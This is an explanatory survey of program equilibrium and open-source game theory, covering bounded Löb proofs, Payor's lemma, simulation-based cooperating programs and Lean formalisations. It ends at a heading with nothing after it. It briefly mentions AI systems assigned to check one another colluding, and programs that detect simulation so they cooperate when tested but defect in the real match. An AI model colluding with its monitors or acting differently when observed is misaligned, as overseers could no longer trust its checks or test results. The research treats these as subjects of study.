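In the simplest version, the program goes through all strings in alphabetical order and checks whether each one is a proof. With Python's 100 printable characters, there are 10²⁰ strings of ten characters, and each additional character multiplies that number by 100. A better order would save time without changing the outcome, and a search that started with the right proof would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjecture that two DupocBots could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer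 using the search methods of existing proof software, but they leave the attempt as an open problem.

Like FairBot, DupocBot is unexploitable at any budget if its proof system is sound. Its behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious. The proof that one copy needs apparently has to describe the other copy's proof, which describes a third proof, and so on. A description of a proof tends to be longer than the proof, so the whole chain could hardly fit into k characters.

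Critch, Dennis and Russell asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty this question at several talks. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect. Besides the argument about the endless chain, the paper describes two common mistakes. Some people look for a reduction to smaller budgets, as in a repeated game, but DupocBot(k) reasons about DupocBot(k), never about DupocBot(k − 1). Others conclude that both moves are possible, but a deterministic program that always finishes makes only one.

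### Löb's theorem with lengths

For large enough k, the two copies cooperate. Critch proved this in 2016 using a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the result in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*.

The parametric bounded Löb theorem concerns a proof system S, such as PA, and a formula p(k) with one free variable k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its own copy". It also involves a number k₁ and an increasing computable function f that grows faster than lg k, which is roughly the number of binary digits in k. Critch, Dennis and Russell use the following form of the theorem.

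- *Assumption.* S proves that for every k > k₁, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).
- *Conclusion.* There is a number k₂ such that S proves that for every k > k₂, p(k).

Without the lengths and the variable k, this is Löb's original theorem. "Parametric" refers to k. The conclusion is that one proof covers all large values of k, so each value doesn't need its own.

The growth condition is needed because a statement about k has to mention k, which takes about lg k symbols. Critch, Dennis and Russell require f(k) > c·lg k for some positive constant c and all large k, but c can't be arbitrarily small. With a tiny c, f(k) could be smaller than the length of p(k) itself, so no proof of p(k) would fit. The theorem's assumption would then hold trivially, even for a false formula such as "k ≠ k". For DupocBot, f(k) is k, which is far more than enough.

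This form of the condition also assumes that if a proof has ℓ characters, S can prove that the proof is valid in at most a fixed multiple of ℓ characters. Critch's general theorem allows any increasing computable function E(ℓ) in place of this multiple. The function f must then grow faster than E(c·lg k) for every constant c, which he writes as f(k) ≻ E(O(lg k)). S must also be able to express every computable function, write the number k in about lg k symbols and introduce abbreviations within a proof.

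### How the proof stays within the budget

The proof follows the earlier proof of Löb's theorem, but it uses a second, much smaller budget s. For f(k) = k, s = (lg k)² works. If k is a trillion, for example, s is about 1,600. □ₖP means "P has a proof of at most k characters", and □ₛP means the same with s in place of k. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula L(k) that means "if this sentence has a proof of at most s characters, then p(k)". S proves every line of the table for all large enough k.

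| Line | S proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L(k) ↔ (□ₛL(k) → p(k)) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | If □ₛL(k), then "□ₛL(k) → p(k)" has a proof only slightly longer than s | Add line 1 to the proof of L(k) |
| 3 | If □ₛL(k), then "□ₛL(k)" has a proof of about E(s) characters | Verify the proof of L(k) |
| 4 | □ₛL(k) → □ₖp(k) | Join the proofs from lines 2 and 3; the total is below k |
| 5 | □ₖp(k) → p(k) | The assumption |
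| 6 | □ₛL(k) → p(k) | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | L(k) | Lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | □ₛL(k) | The proof of line 7 fits into s characters |
| 9 | p(k) | Lines 6 and 8 |

The small budget s must be small enough at line 4 that S can verify a proof of s characters in fewer than k characters, and large enough at line 8 to hold a proof of L(k). The general proof at line 7 has a fixed length and covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k characters. Setting s to the square of lg k therefore meets both requirements when k is large enough, since s eventually exceeds the length of the proof of L(k) and k eventually exceeds the length of the verification.

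The proof therefore avoids the endless chain that most of the audience expected. It never has to describe a search through k characters, and it verifies only proofs much shorter than that.

### How large the budget must be

To apply the theorem to DupocBot, let p(k) be the sentence that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its own copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates. S can prove this from the code for every k, so the assumption holds with f(k) = k and k₁ = 0. The theorem then gives one proof that p(k) holds for all k > k₂. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k to its length, so once k is large enough, the finished proof fits into k characters and both programs find a proof and cooperate.

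Critch's argument shows that such a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Critch, Dennis and Russell ask readers to predict the outcome of a similar match with k = 10¹², but their theorems cover only "large" k, and the paper doesn't show that 10¹² is large enough.

Duclaux and colleagues rely on fewer assumptions, but they don't compute a threshold either. They specify a concrete proof system and prove that the resources needed to verify a proof are bounded by a polynomial of degree 16 in its length. This is weaker than the linear bound that Critch, Dennis and Russell assume, but it is enough for the theorem. The budget k must then exceed a multiple of (lg k)¹⁶, which requires k above 10³² even with the constants ignored, so the bound alone guarantees nothing at realistic budgets. The true threshold may be far lower, because the polynomial is only an upper limit on the resources needed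 for one step.

Programs don't have to be identical to cooperate. Critch's second theorem covers a class of agents he calls G-fair, which, roughly, cooperate with any opponent whose cooperation is easy to verify. DupocBot defects against a cooperative opponent if the opponent's code is too complicated for a short proof that it cooperates.

A randomised DupocBot cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and otherwise defects. When the proof search limit k is large and q is at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.9, this minimum is 0.8, or 0.81 if the programs are known to use independent sources of randomness.

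Another program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves the conditional "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot and with a copy of itself, even though two copies might seem to be waiting for each other. Here p(k) is the sentence that both programs cooperate. Getting from a proof of p(k) to a proof of the conditional takes a few more lines, so Critch, Dennis and Russell apply the theorem with f(k) = k/2, which leaves half the budget for them.

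The same effect can make a program act against its programmer's intentions. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". For large enough k, it defects against every program, including CooperateBot. Suppose DIMCID had a proof that it defects. The conditional would follow, because its first half would be false, and DIMCID's rule would then make it defect. The sentence "DIMCID defects" therefore satisfies the assumption of Löb's theorem, whatever the opponent does. Duclaux and colleagues thus show that the 2022 paper is wrong to give mutual cooperation as the answer to its exercise on DIMCID and CooperateBot.

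### Cooperating unless there is a proof of defection

CupodBot(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses the rule of DupocBot(k):

```
CupodBot(k)(X):
    if some proof of at most k characters
       shows "X(CupodBot(k)) = D":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof of ten characters shows that DefectBot defects. CupodBot(10⁹) defects because its limit is long enough for such a proof. A billion characters is around 200,000 pages, and Critch, Dennis and Russell expect that a hardworking undergraduate could write out the proof by hand.

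For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other and earn 1 each, while two DupocBots cooperate and earn 3 each. Many readers have expected CupodBot to achieve mutual cooperation more easily because it seems kinder. It defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never exploits an opponent, whereas DupocBot never lets an opponent exploit it.

This is the bounded form of the earlier result about reversing FairBot's rule. The proof is the same as DupocBot's, with p(k) as the sentence that CupodBot(k) defects against its own copy. But two copies of CupodBot(10) cooperate, because no relevant proof fits within that budget. With a large enough budget, each copy proves that the other defects, so both defect and end up worse off.

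Critch, Dennis and Russell suggest that something similar could happen to organisations. Two companies might cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then opened their rules and records to each other, a prediction of defection could become self-fulfilling. The three researchers advise organisations to adopt policies like DupocBot's before revealing their inner workings. They also sketch a signed statement, not a contract, in which two such organisations record their inspections of each other and conclude that both will cooperate. The comparison is suggestive, but the theorem covers reasoners that can represent their own reasoning and the effort it takes, and the researchers say that agents without these abilities shouldn't be expected to behave as it predicts.

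### DupocBot against CupodBot

The 2022 paper conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet, but it left the question open. It rejected an argument from symmetry because exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. The argument was that CupodBot looks like DupocBot with C and D exchanged, so the two should make opposite moves, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. But if a system codes C as 0 and D as 1, for example, exchanging 0 and 1 throughout a proof turns most of its arithmetic into nonsense. Proofs about C and proofs about D might then differ in length, and one program could find a proof where the other's search runs out.

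Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 for a proof system in which the exchange works exactly. The system is PA with two new constants, one for each move, and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which. The system includes this axiom in both orders, so exchanging the constants turns one version into the other. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

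A sentence refers to a program by a code number, and an ordinary number contains neither constant, so exchanging the constants in "DupocBot cooperates" would produce "DupocBot defects", but the argument needs "CupodBot defects". Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program and its mirror image the same number, along with an instruction to insert the two constants in one order or the other. Exchanging the constants then turns each program's name into that of its mirror image.

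The argument, which they call transposition, has four steps.

1. Take any proof and exchange the two constants throughout. The logical steps remain valid, PA's own axioms don't mention the constants, and the extra axiom becomes its other version. The result is a proof of the exchanged sentence with exactly the same length.
2. A search with budget k therefore succeeds if and only if the mirrored search succeeds. So if X makes some move against Y, the mirror image of X makes the opposite move against the mirror image of Y.
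3. Now let Y be the mirror image of X. The mirror image of Y is X again, so by step 2, Y makes the opposite move against X from the one that X makes against Y.
4. CupodBot(k) is the mirror image of DupocBot(k), so one of them cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. The proof doesn't estimate any lengths, so the result holds at every budget, with no unknown threshold.

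The table of worlds gives the same answer for unlimited searches. At world 0 everything is provable, so FairBot cooperates and the unlimited CupodBot defects. At world 1, FairBot can no longer prove that CupodBot cooperates, so it defects. CupodBot can no longer prove that FairBot defects, so it cooperates. Neither action changes at later worlds.

Duclaux and colleagues proved their result for their own system, which they designed to make the exchange exact. Critch, Dennis and Russell had posed the problem for any system that meets their efficiency assumptions. If proofs about one move are slightly shorter than proofs about the other, step 1 fails and the argument does not resolve the problem.

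### When a program must prove that a search fails

In that match, CupodBot cooperates because its search fails, and DupocBot cannot prove within its budget that CupodBot cooperates. The same difficulty arises in other matches, but they have no symmetry that determines the outcome.

If a search with a budget of k symbols fails, S can always prove that it fails by checking the finitely many candidate proofs one by one. But this proof may be much longer than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that it cannot always fit within the budget. AntiBot searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate, and S, which is sound, would have proved something false. So AntiBot defects, and the statement that it defects is true but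 has no proof of at most k symbols. A proof that the search fails needs only a few more lines to become a proof of that statement, so in general it can't be short either.

AntiBot is contrived to defeat such proofs, but CupodTrollBot(k) is a simpler program that poses a harder question. It searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly that of CupodBot(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot(k) has a different text, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates with it at every budget. DupocBot should cooperate in return, but to do so it must prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same budget, fails.

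Nobody knows whether the proof can fit within the search limit. If it does, both programs cooperate and earn 3 each. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodTrollBot gets 0.

The question is connected to an older one about consistency. A contradiction lets S prove any sentence in a few more lines, including the false sentence that DupocBot is CupodBot. So if S could prove a contradiction in somewhat fewer than k symbols, CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. A proof that the search fails therefore also proves that S has no contradiction up to nearly that length. Con(n) is the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot finds its proof, then S proves Con(n) in only slightly more than k symbols, for an n just below k.

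By Gödel's second theorem, S cannot prove its own consistency outright. It can prove Con(n) for each particular n, because that takes only a finite check. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work of 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols for some positive constant ε. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pudlák also showed that for a large class of natural theories the shortest proof is no longer than some polynomial in n.

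Neither bound settles whether Con(n) can be proved in about n symbols, which Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. A proof of 2n symbols would be too long to help DupocBot. If every proof of Con(n) needs appreciably more than n symbols, then DupocBot defects against CupodTrollBot at large budgets.

The difficulty arises because the two budgets are equal. A DupocBot with a much larger budget than CupodTrollBot's should be able to prove that the smaller search fails, since a polynomial number of symbols would be enough. But two players can't each have a much larger budget than the other. Even a larger budget might not help against an opponent that searches for proofs in a stronger system. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Pudlák conjectures that for every theory there is a second theory whose bounded consistency statements have no polynomial-length proofs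 in the first. He also conjectures that adding the first theory's consistency to it as an axiom produces such a second theory.

The same uncertainty affects PrudentBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell asked whether a version with limited search exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. It makes the same two checks as the original, but runs both in one proof system with one budget k, instead of using PA+1 for the second. The table gives its results for large k, with PrudentBot's move first.

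| Opponent | If the needed proof doesn't fit into k | If it fits |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| DupocBot | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |

DupocBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot because a proof search fails. To cooperate with DupocBot or a copy of itself, PrudentBot therefore needs a proof that a search with budget k fails. Of the results that distinguished the original PrudentBot, only its exploitation of CooperateBot is certain to hold for this bounded version.

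In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that bounded versions of its results had yet to be proved. Critch had already proved a bounded version for FairBot's match with itself, but PrudentBot's matches with FairBot and with itself are still open when both programs use the same proof system and proof-search budget.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, as the exercise about DIMCID showed. Two groups have therefore written bounded versions of the theory in Lean 4, so that a computer can check every step.

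*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers nine programs. It gives proofs, written by hand, of the outcomes of all 45 pairings, including each program against itself. It also describes a system of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into theorems that Lean can check. Working on its own, the system re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes.

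Duclaux and colleagues produced a much larger formalisation, with about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They took it on because they worried that AI systems assigned to check one another might collude instead, and they used mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as the model of collusion. They designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months.

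About 96,000 of the lines deal with the bounded form of the rule that if a sentence is provable, it is provably provable. Line 3 of the proof above uses this rule when S verifies a proof of L(k), and Critch, Dennis and Russell had assumed how long a proof this step needs. The formalisation also covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program's match with itself. It proves the outcome of 69. For each of the other nine, it proves what happens if a certain short proof exists and what happens if it doesn't. Finding that proof would settle the bounded consistency problem.

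Language models wrote these proofs, but that matters little because Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each logical step, accepts only valid proofs. The kernel cannot check whether the definitions express what Duclaux and colleagues intended. They identify ten definitions that a reader has to trust, including those of proof length, the bounded box and the rules for running a program. They also rely on an existing Lean library for the underlying logic.

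## Closing the circle without Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem gives two FairBots a proof that they cooperate, but the argument relies on a self-referential sentence that has nothing to do with the game. Two later proposals avoid the theorem. James Payor found a shorter argument about provability, which Critch applied to groups of agents. Caspar Oesterheld went back to running the opponent's code and used a random choice to end the regress.

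### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma states that, for any sentence E, if PA proves □(□E → E) → E, then PA proves E. Critch presented it in 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* and explained it in plain words in a sequel, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. In his reading, E is "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group trustworthy if □E → E holds, that is, if the group cooperates whenever it verifies that it will. The lemma's hypothesis is then that the group will cooperate if it verifies its own trustworthiness.

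| Line | PA proves | Reason | Critch's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E → (□E → E) | Tautology | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □E → □(□E → E) | Rules 1 and 2 on line 1 | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□E → E) → E | The assumption | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. |
| 4 | □E → E | Lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy. |
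| 5 | □(□E → E) | Rule 1 on line 4 | It is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 6 | E | Lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates. |

This proof takes six lines instead of the twelve in Löb's proof, and it does not use the third of Löb's three rules about provability, □A → □□A. It also has no counterpart to Löb's sentence L, because E already has the circular structure that L supplied. The programs still need quining to refer to their own text, because E is partly about their own moves.

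Critch states his theorem for three agents, which may use different proof systems as long as each includes PA. Let E be the statement that all three agents cooperate, and let □X mean that all three systems prove X. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E, so all three cooperate if all three systems prove it. This gives □(□E → E) → E, which is what the lemma assumes, so E follows. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this proof, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

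The formal definition of "trustworthy" is weaker than the word suggests. If PA is sound, even a group of DefectBots satisfies it, because PA never proves that they cooperate and a conditional with a false first half is true. Participants in the discussion of Critch's theorem worried that agents might cooperate merely because they had proved that no proof of cooperation exists. This can't happen with unlimited searches, because no consistent system that includes PA can prove that its own search for a proof fails.

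### The same rule in another form

In GL, □(□E → E) and □E are equivalent. Axiom 3 is the implication from □(□E → E) to □E, and line 2 of the table is its converse. So an agent that looks for a proof of □E → E makes the same move as one that looks for a proof of E, and the hypothesis of Payor's lemma is equivalent to that of Löb's theorem. For unlimited searches in PA, the lemma gives a shorter proof but no new result.

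Weaker logics do separate the two. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma holds even in K, the weakest standard modal logic, which has rules 1 and 2 but not rule 3. The worlds of K need not form a numbered line. Each world sees some set of worlds, which may include itself, and □P is true at a world if P is true at every world it sees.

In a model with a single world that sees only itself, □E is true exactly when E is, so FairBot's equation E ↔ □E again has two solutions, one with E true and one with E false. But □E → E is true in either case, so □(□E → E) is true too. The equation E ↔ □(□E → E) therefore has only one solution, in which E is true.

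A proof from the discussion of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* works for every arrangement of worlds. Suppose E ↔ □(□E → E) holds at every world, but E is false at some world u. Then □(□E → E) is false at u, so u sees a world v where □E is true and E is false. By the same reasoning, v sees a world where E is false. But □E is true at v, so E is true at every world v sees, which is a contradiction. Therefore E is true at every world.

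Logics weaker than PA's might matter for agents that hold probable beliefs instead of proofs. In the podcast episode *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) treats proofs as a model of well-founded beliefs and hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs too. According to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, the theorem fails in reflective theories of logical uncertainty, which assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. A probabilistic version of Payor's lemma is one proposed substitute.

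### A two-player rule and a failed PrudentBot

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* adapts the idea to two players. Let A mean that the program cooperates and B that its opponent does. The program cooperates if PA proves □A → B, which says that if the program's cooperation is provable, the opponent cooperates. The program can therefore take its own cooperation as given, without tracing the opponent's reasoning about it. To show that two such programs cooperate, the tutorial assumes that one of them defects and finds a contradiction two worlds down in the Kripke frame, where its author's earlier proof for the ordinary FairBot needed four.

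This program is also FairBot. A participant in the discussion of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives the argument, which starts from A ↔ □(□A → B).

1. A is equivalent to a sentence that begins with a box, so by rule 3, A implies □A, which in turn implies □□A.
2. A also implies □(□A → B), which by rule 2 gives □□A → □B. Together with step 1, this shows that A implies □B.
3. B implies □A → B, so □B implies □(□A → B), which is A.

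A is therefore equivalent to □B, which is FairBot's rule. A July 2026 follow-up to the tutorial is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

In the comments below the tutorial, its author also proposed a PrudentBot that doesn't refer to DefectBot. It makes two checks, one assuming a proof that it cooperates and the other assuming a proof that it defects:

A ↔ □(□A → B) ∧ □(□¬A → ¬B).

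The new PrudentBot is supposed to cooperate only with opponents that would match its move. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA is consistent. The new PrudentBot's second check needs a similar proof about FairBot, but inside a box, where that assumption isn't available in PA. The author could no longer show that the new PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate, and called the problem apparently fatal.

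The table of worlds shows that it is. At world 0 everything is provable, so □A and □¬A are both true. The first check then passes only if the opponent cooperates at world 0, and the second only if it defects there, so one of them must fail. From world 1 on, this program therefore defects against everyone, including its own copy.

The original PrudentBot avoided this by using PA+1 for its second check, but that doesn't fix the new version. With PA+1, the program cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy, but it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Once the program cooperates at world 0, □¬A is false at every later world, so □¬A → ¬B is true there even though CooperateBot never defects. The formula was meant to express how the opponent would respond to defection, but an ordinary "if … then" can't express that when its first half is false.

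### Payor's lemma with limited proofs

The lemma might also save work when proof searches are limited. The bounded version of Löb's theorem requires one proof to verify another when only the other's maximum length is known. Payor's argument has to verify only the proof of line 4, which is short and already written out.

The two length limits must be chosen carefully, though. Suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that "if a proof of at most s characters shows that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If k is enormously larger than s, the program may prove by brute force that no proof of at most s characters shows that it cooperates. The conditional is then true because its "if" part is false, so the program cooperates even with DefectBot.

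A design in the discussion of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* avoids this by making the inner limit longer than the outer one. For each i up to k, the program looks for a proof of i characters that its opponent cooperates if the program's own cooperation has a proof of i + C characters. The constant C covers the extra characters needed to turn the proof it finds into a proof that it cooperates. Suppose the program found a proof that its cooperation had no proof of i + C characters. It would then cooperate, and its cooperation would have a proof of that length, so the system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, the program never finds such a proof. A fixed C looks optimistic, because verifying a longer proof takes more characters, but an allowance that grows with i could serve the same purpose.

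The discussion gives only rough estimates of the lengths involved. Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) presented five closely related designs.

### The ε-grounded FairBot

Simulation fails when two programs run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) prevents this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent.

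```
EpsilonGroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return X(EpsilonGroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies play, each program may run the other, which may run the first again, and so on, but every run has a chance ε of stopping the chain. The chance that the chain goes on for more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length, including the first run, is

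ε · 1 + (1 − ε)ε · 2 + (1 − ε)²ε · 3 + … = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.01, a chain averages 100 runs, and fewer than one chain in a hundred goes past 500. The last program returns C, and each earlier program copies that result, so both players always cooperate, however small ε is. Only one of the two programs needs the random step, since that step also stops the chain against a program that always simulates its opponent.

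Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. His program either cooperates outright, as tit for tat does in the first round, or copies the opponent's simulated move, as tit for tat copies the previous one. He generalises this to other two-player games by turning any repeated-game strategy that responds only to the opponent's latest move into a program for the single round. The program has the same properties as the strategy.

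One of those properties is a slight weakness against opponents that always defect. Tit for tat loses the first round to them, and the ε-grounded FairBot loses to DefectBot with probability ε, in which case DefectBot gets 5 and its opponent gets 0. Otherwise both get 1. On average, DefectBot earns 1 + 4ε and the ε-grounded FairBot earns 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, that is 1.04 against 0.99.

### How large ε can be

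DefectBot earns less than 3 against this program if ε is below 1/2, but another opponent might do better. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability

c = ε + (1 − ε)q,

because it either cooperates outright or copies the result of a fresh run of the opponent. The two moves are independent, so the opponent's average payoff is

3qc + 5(1 − q)c + (1 − q)(1 − c).

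Substituting for c and subtracting the result from 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, gives

(1 − q)[2 − 4ε − (1 − ε)q].

The opponent has nothing to gain if this is never negative. The expression in square brackets is smallest when q is close to 1, where it approaches 1 − 3ε, so the condition is ε ≤ 1/3.

An opponent that rarely defects is therefore the hardest to deter. When it defects and the other player still cooperates, it gains 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. But each percentage point of defection also makes the other player defect in (1 − ε) of a percentage point of matches, and the opponent loses 3 in each of those. Rare defection fails to raise its score only if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2. With ε = 0.4, for instance, DefectBot averages only 2.6, but a program that cooperates nine times in ten averages slightly more than 3.

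The calculation applies to any program that finishes when it reads the ε-grounded FairBot's text, even if the program has no fixed probability written into it. Such a program cooperates with some definite probability, and its simulated run cooperates with the same probability because it reads the same text. So for ε ≤ 1/3, no program with a private source of randomness gains by deviating, and two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium.

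### Provers and simulators together

A proof-based FairBot may face the ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the two programs cooperate. Let G mean that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based FairBot, and let F mean that the proof-based FairBot cooperates in return.

1. PA proves F → G. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move, so if the opponent cooperates, it cooperates in both cases.
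2. PA proves □G → F, because this is how the proof-based FairBot works.
3. PA therefore proves □G → G, and by Löb's theorem it proves G.

The proof-based FairBot finds the proof of G and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too. For the proof-based FairBot, the match is much like playing a copy of itself. PA can reason about the random choice by treating it as a string of random bits and considering the strings that trigger outright cooperation separately from those that don't.

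CIMCIC, which looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", has an even easier task. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, that sentence follows directly from the code, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot needs a small change, because the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and so fails PrudentBot's second check. Oesterheld's variant requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot copies the defection with probability 1 − ε and otherwise cooperates.

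Oesterheld concludes that any two of these four kinds of program cooperate and form an equilibrium. He uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and allows ε up to 2/3. This limit is higher because exploiting a cooperator gains only 1 instead of 2. None of the four cooperates with CliqueBot. The result is good evidence that these programs are robust, because two programmers don't have to choose the same method, let alone write the same text. It assumes unlimited proof searches, and Oesterheld sets aside the question of proof length.

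### What simulation can sustain

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer ask how many of the outcomes that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs support can also be supported by simulation.

With three players, the original design may never finish running. If a program runs both of its opponents whenever it doesn't stop immediately, each run starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow. With ε = 0.1, the probability that the process ever finishes is at most 1/9. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent works in some games, but not in those where a player must know who defected first to punish the right one.

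They solve this by choosing the depth of the simulation before it starts. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. This count is the program's "time step". At step 0 it moves without simulating anyone. At a higher step it runs all the programs at every lower step, by giving them the same list with some numbers removed from the front, and responds to the resulting history of moves. The step falls with each level of simulation, so the process ends. A program's input doesn't show how many steps lie above its own, so the program can't determine whether it is the real player or a simulation. Many of the runs are identical, and unless the programs store and reuse the results, the average running time is infinite for small ε.

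If the players share one random list, these programs can support every outcome that gives each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could limit them to, including outcomes that require the players to randomise together.

Without a shared list, the range is smaller. In the paper's example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the two lowest-numbered defectors get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. Two pirates who both hire a lawyer can force a split of 9 each, whatever the third does, but one pirate's lawyer can't stop a defector. Defecting in return doesn't hurt pirate 1 or pirate 2, who would still get 14, so the other two pirates can punish either of them only by both hiring the lawyer in the same match.

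Now each pirate draws a time step separately, and a program at one step can observe only what the others do at lower steps. Let t be the highest step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose she defects from step t on. She gains from this unless pirate 2 often notices, and with these payoffs, deterring her requires him to reach step t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 could defect from step t + 1 on, and deterring him would require pirate 1 to reach step t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t. The paper proves that programs can't sustain full cooperation here if they learn about each other only by simulation and don't punish a deviator by refusing to finish. Programs that compare each other's text can sustain it, because all the players notice a changed text at once.

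The gap closes for the new programs when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. In other games, different simulation-based programs can do better. For example, suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who then receives $6. Player 2 can keep everything or return $4. The paper shows that the time-step programs can't sustain an equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns $4, but a simpler pair of programs can. Player 2's program always returns $4. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return $4.

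A single run wouldn't be enough. If player 2 switched to a program that keeps everything with probability q, one check would leave player 2 with (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average. At q = 1/4 that is $2.25, more than the $2 from playing honestly. With two checks the average becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2.

### Proof or simulation

The proof that two FairBots cooperate has a fixed length, whereas the ε-grounded FairBot's chain of simulations gets longer as ε gets smaller. Reducing the loss to DefectBot therefore increases running time, and Filan suggested to Oesterheld that the repeated calls were wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip them, since every program in the chain will just pass on a C. In practice, simulation is usually faster anyway, because running a short program a hundred times takes far less computation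 than searching alphabetically for even a ten-character proof. The exception is a match against a proof-based opponent, because the simulator then has to run the opponent's entire proof search.

FairBot is unexploitable if its proof system is sound, whereas the ε-grounded FairBot can suffer a small loss, whose size its author can choose in advance. Neither exploits CooperateBot, and it is hard to make a simulator do so. The simulator would have to check how its opponent responds to both cooperation and defection, and with two calls at each level, the number of simulations multiplies again.

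Oesterheld also gives a reason not to exploit CooperateBot, which applies when a strategically minded person wrote the opposing program. That person might choose at random from a sequence of programs. The first is CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and each later program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program before it. A player who meets CooperateBot may then be inside a simulation run by the second program, which will defect if the player defects. Oesterheld accepts that the argument gives no reason to cooperate with a rock that happens to have "cooperate" written on it.

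Simulation's advantage over proof is clearest when code is hard to understand. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but a simulator only has to run it. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes such proofs as beyond its author's skill even for ordinary programs, and simulation as more intuitive, though potentially slow. But simulation depends on the opponent finishing and behaving as it does in the real match. In the formal game, both runs receive the same input, so a program cannot tell them apart. Real software can often read a clock or check for a network connection, and a program that detected the simulation could cooperate there and defect in the match.

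## What happened when such programs were written and played

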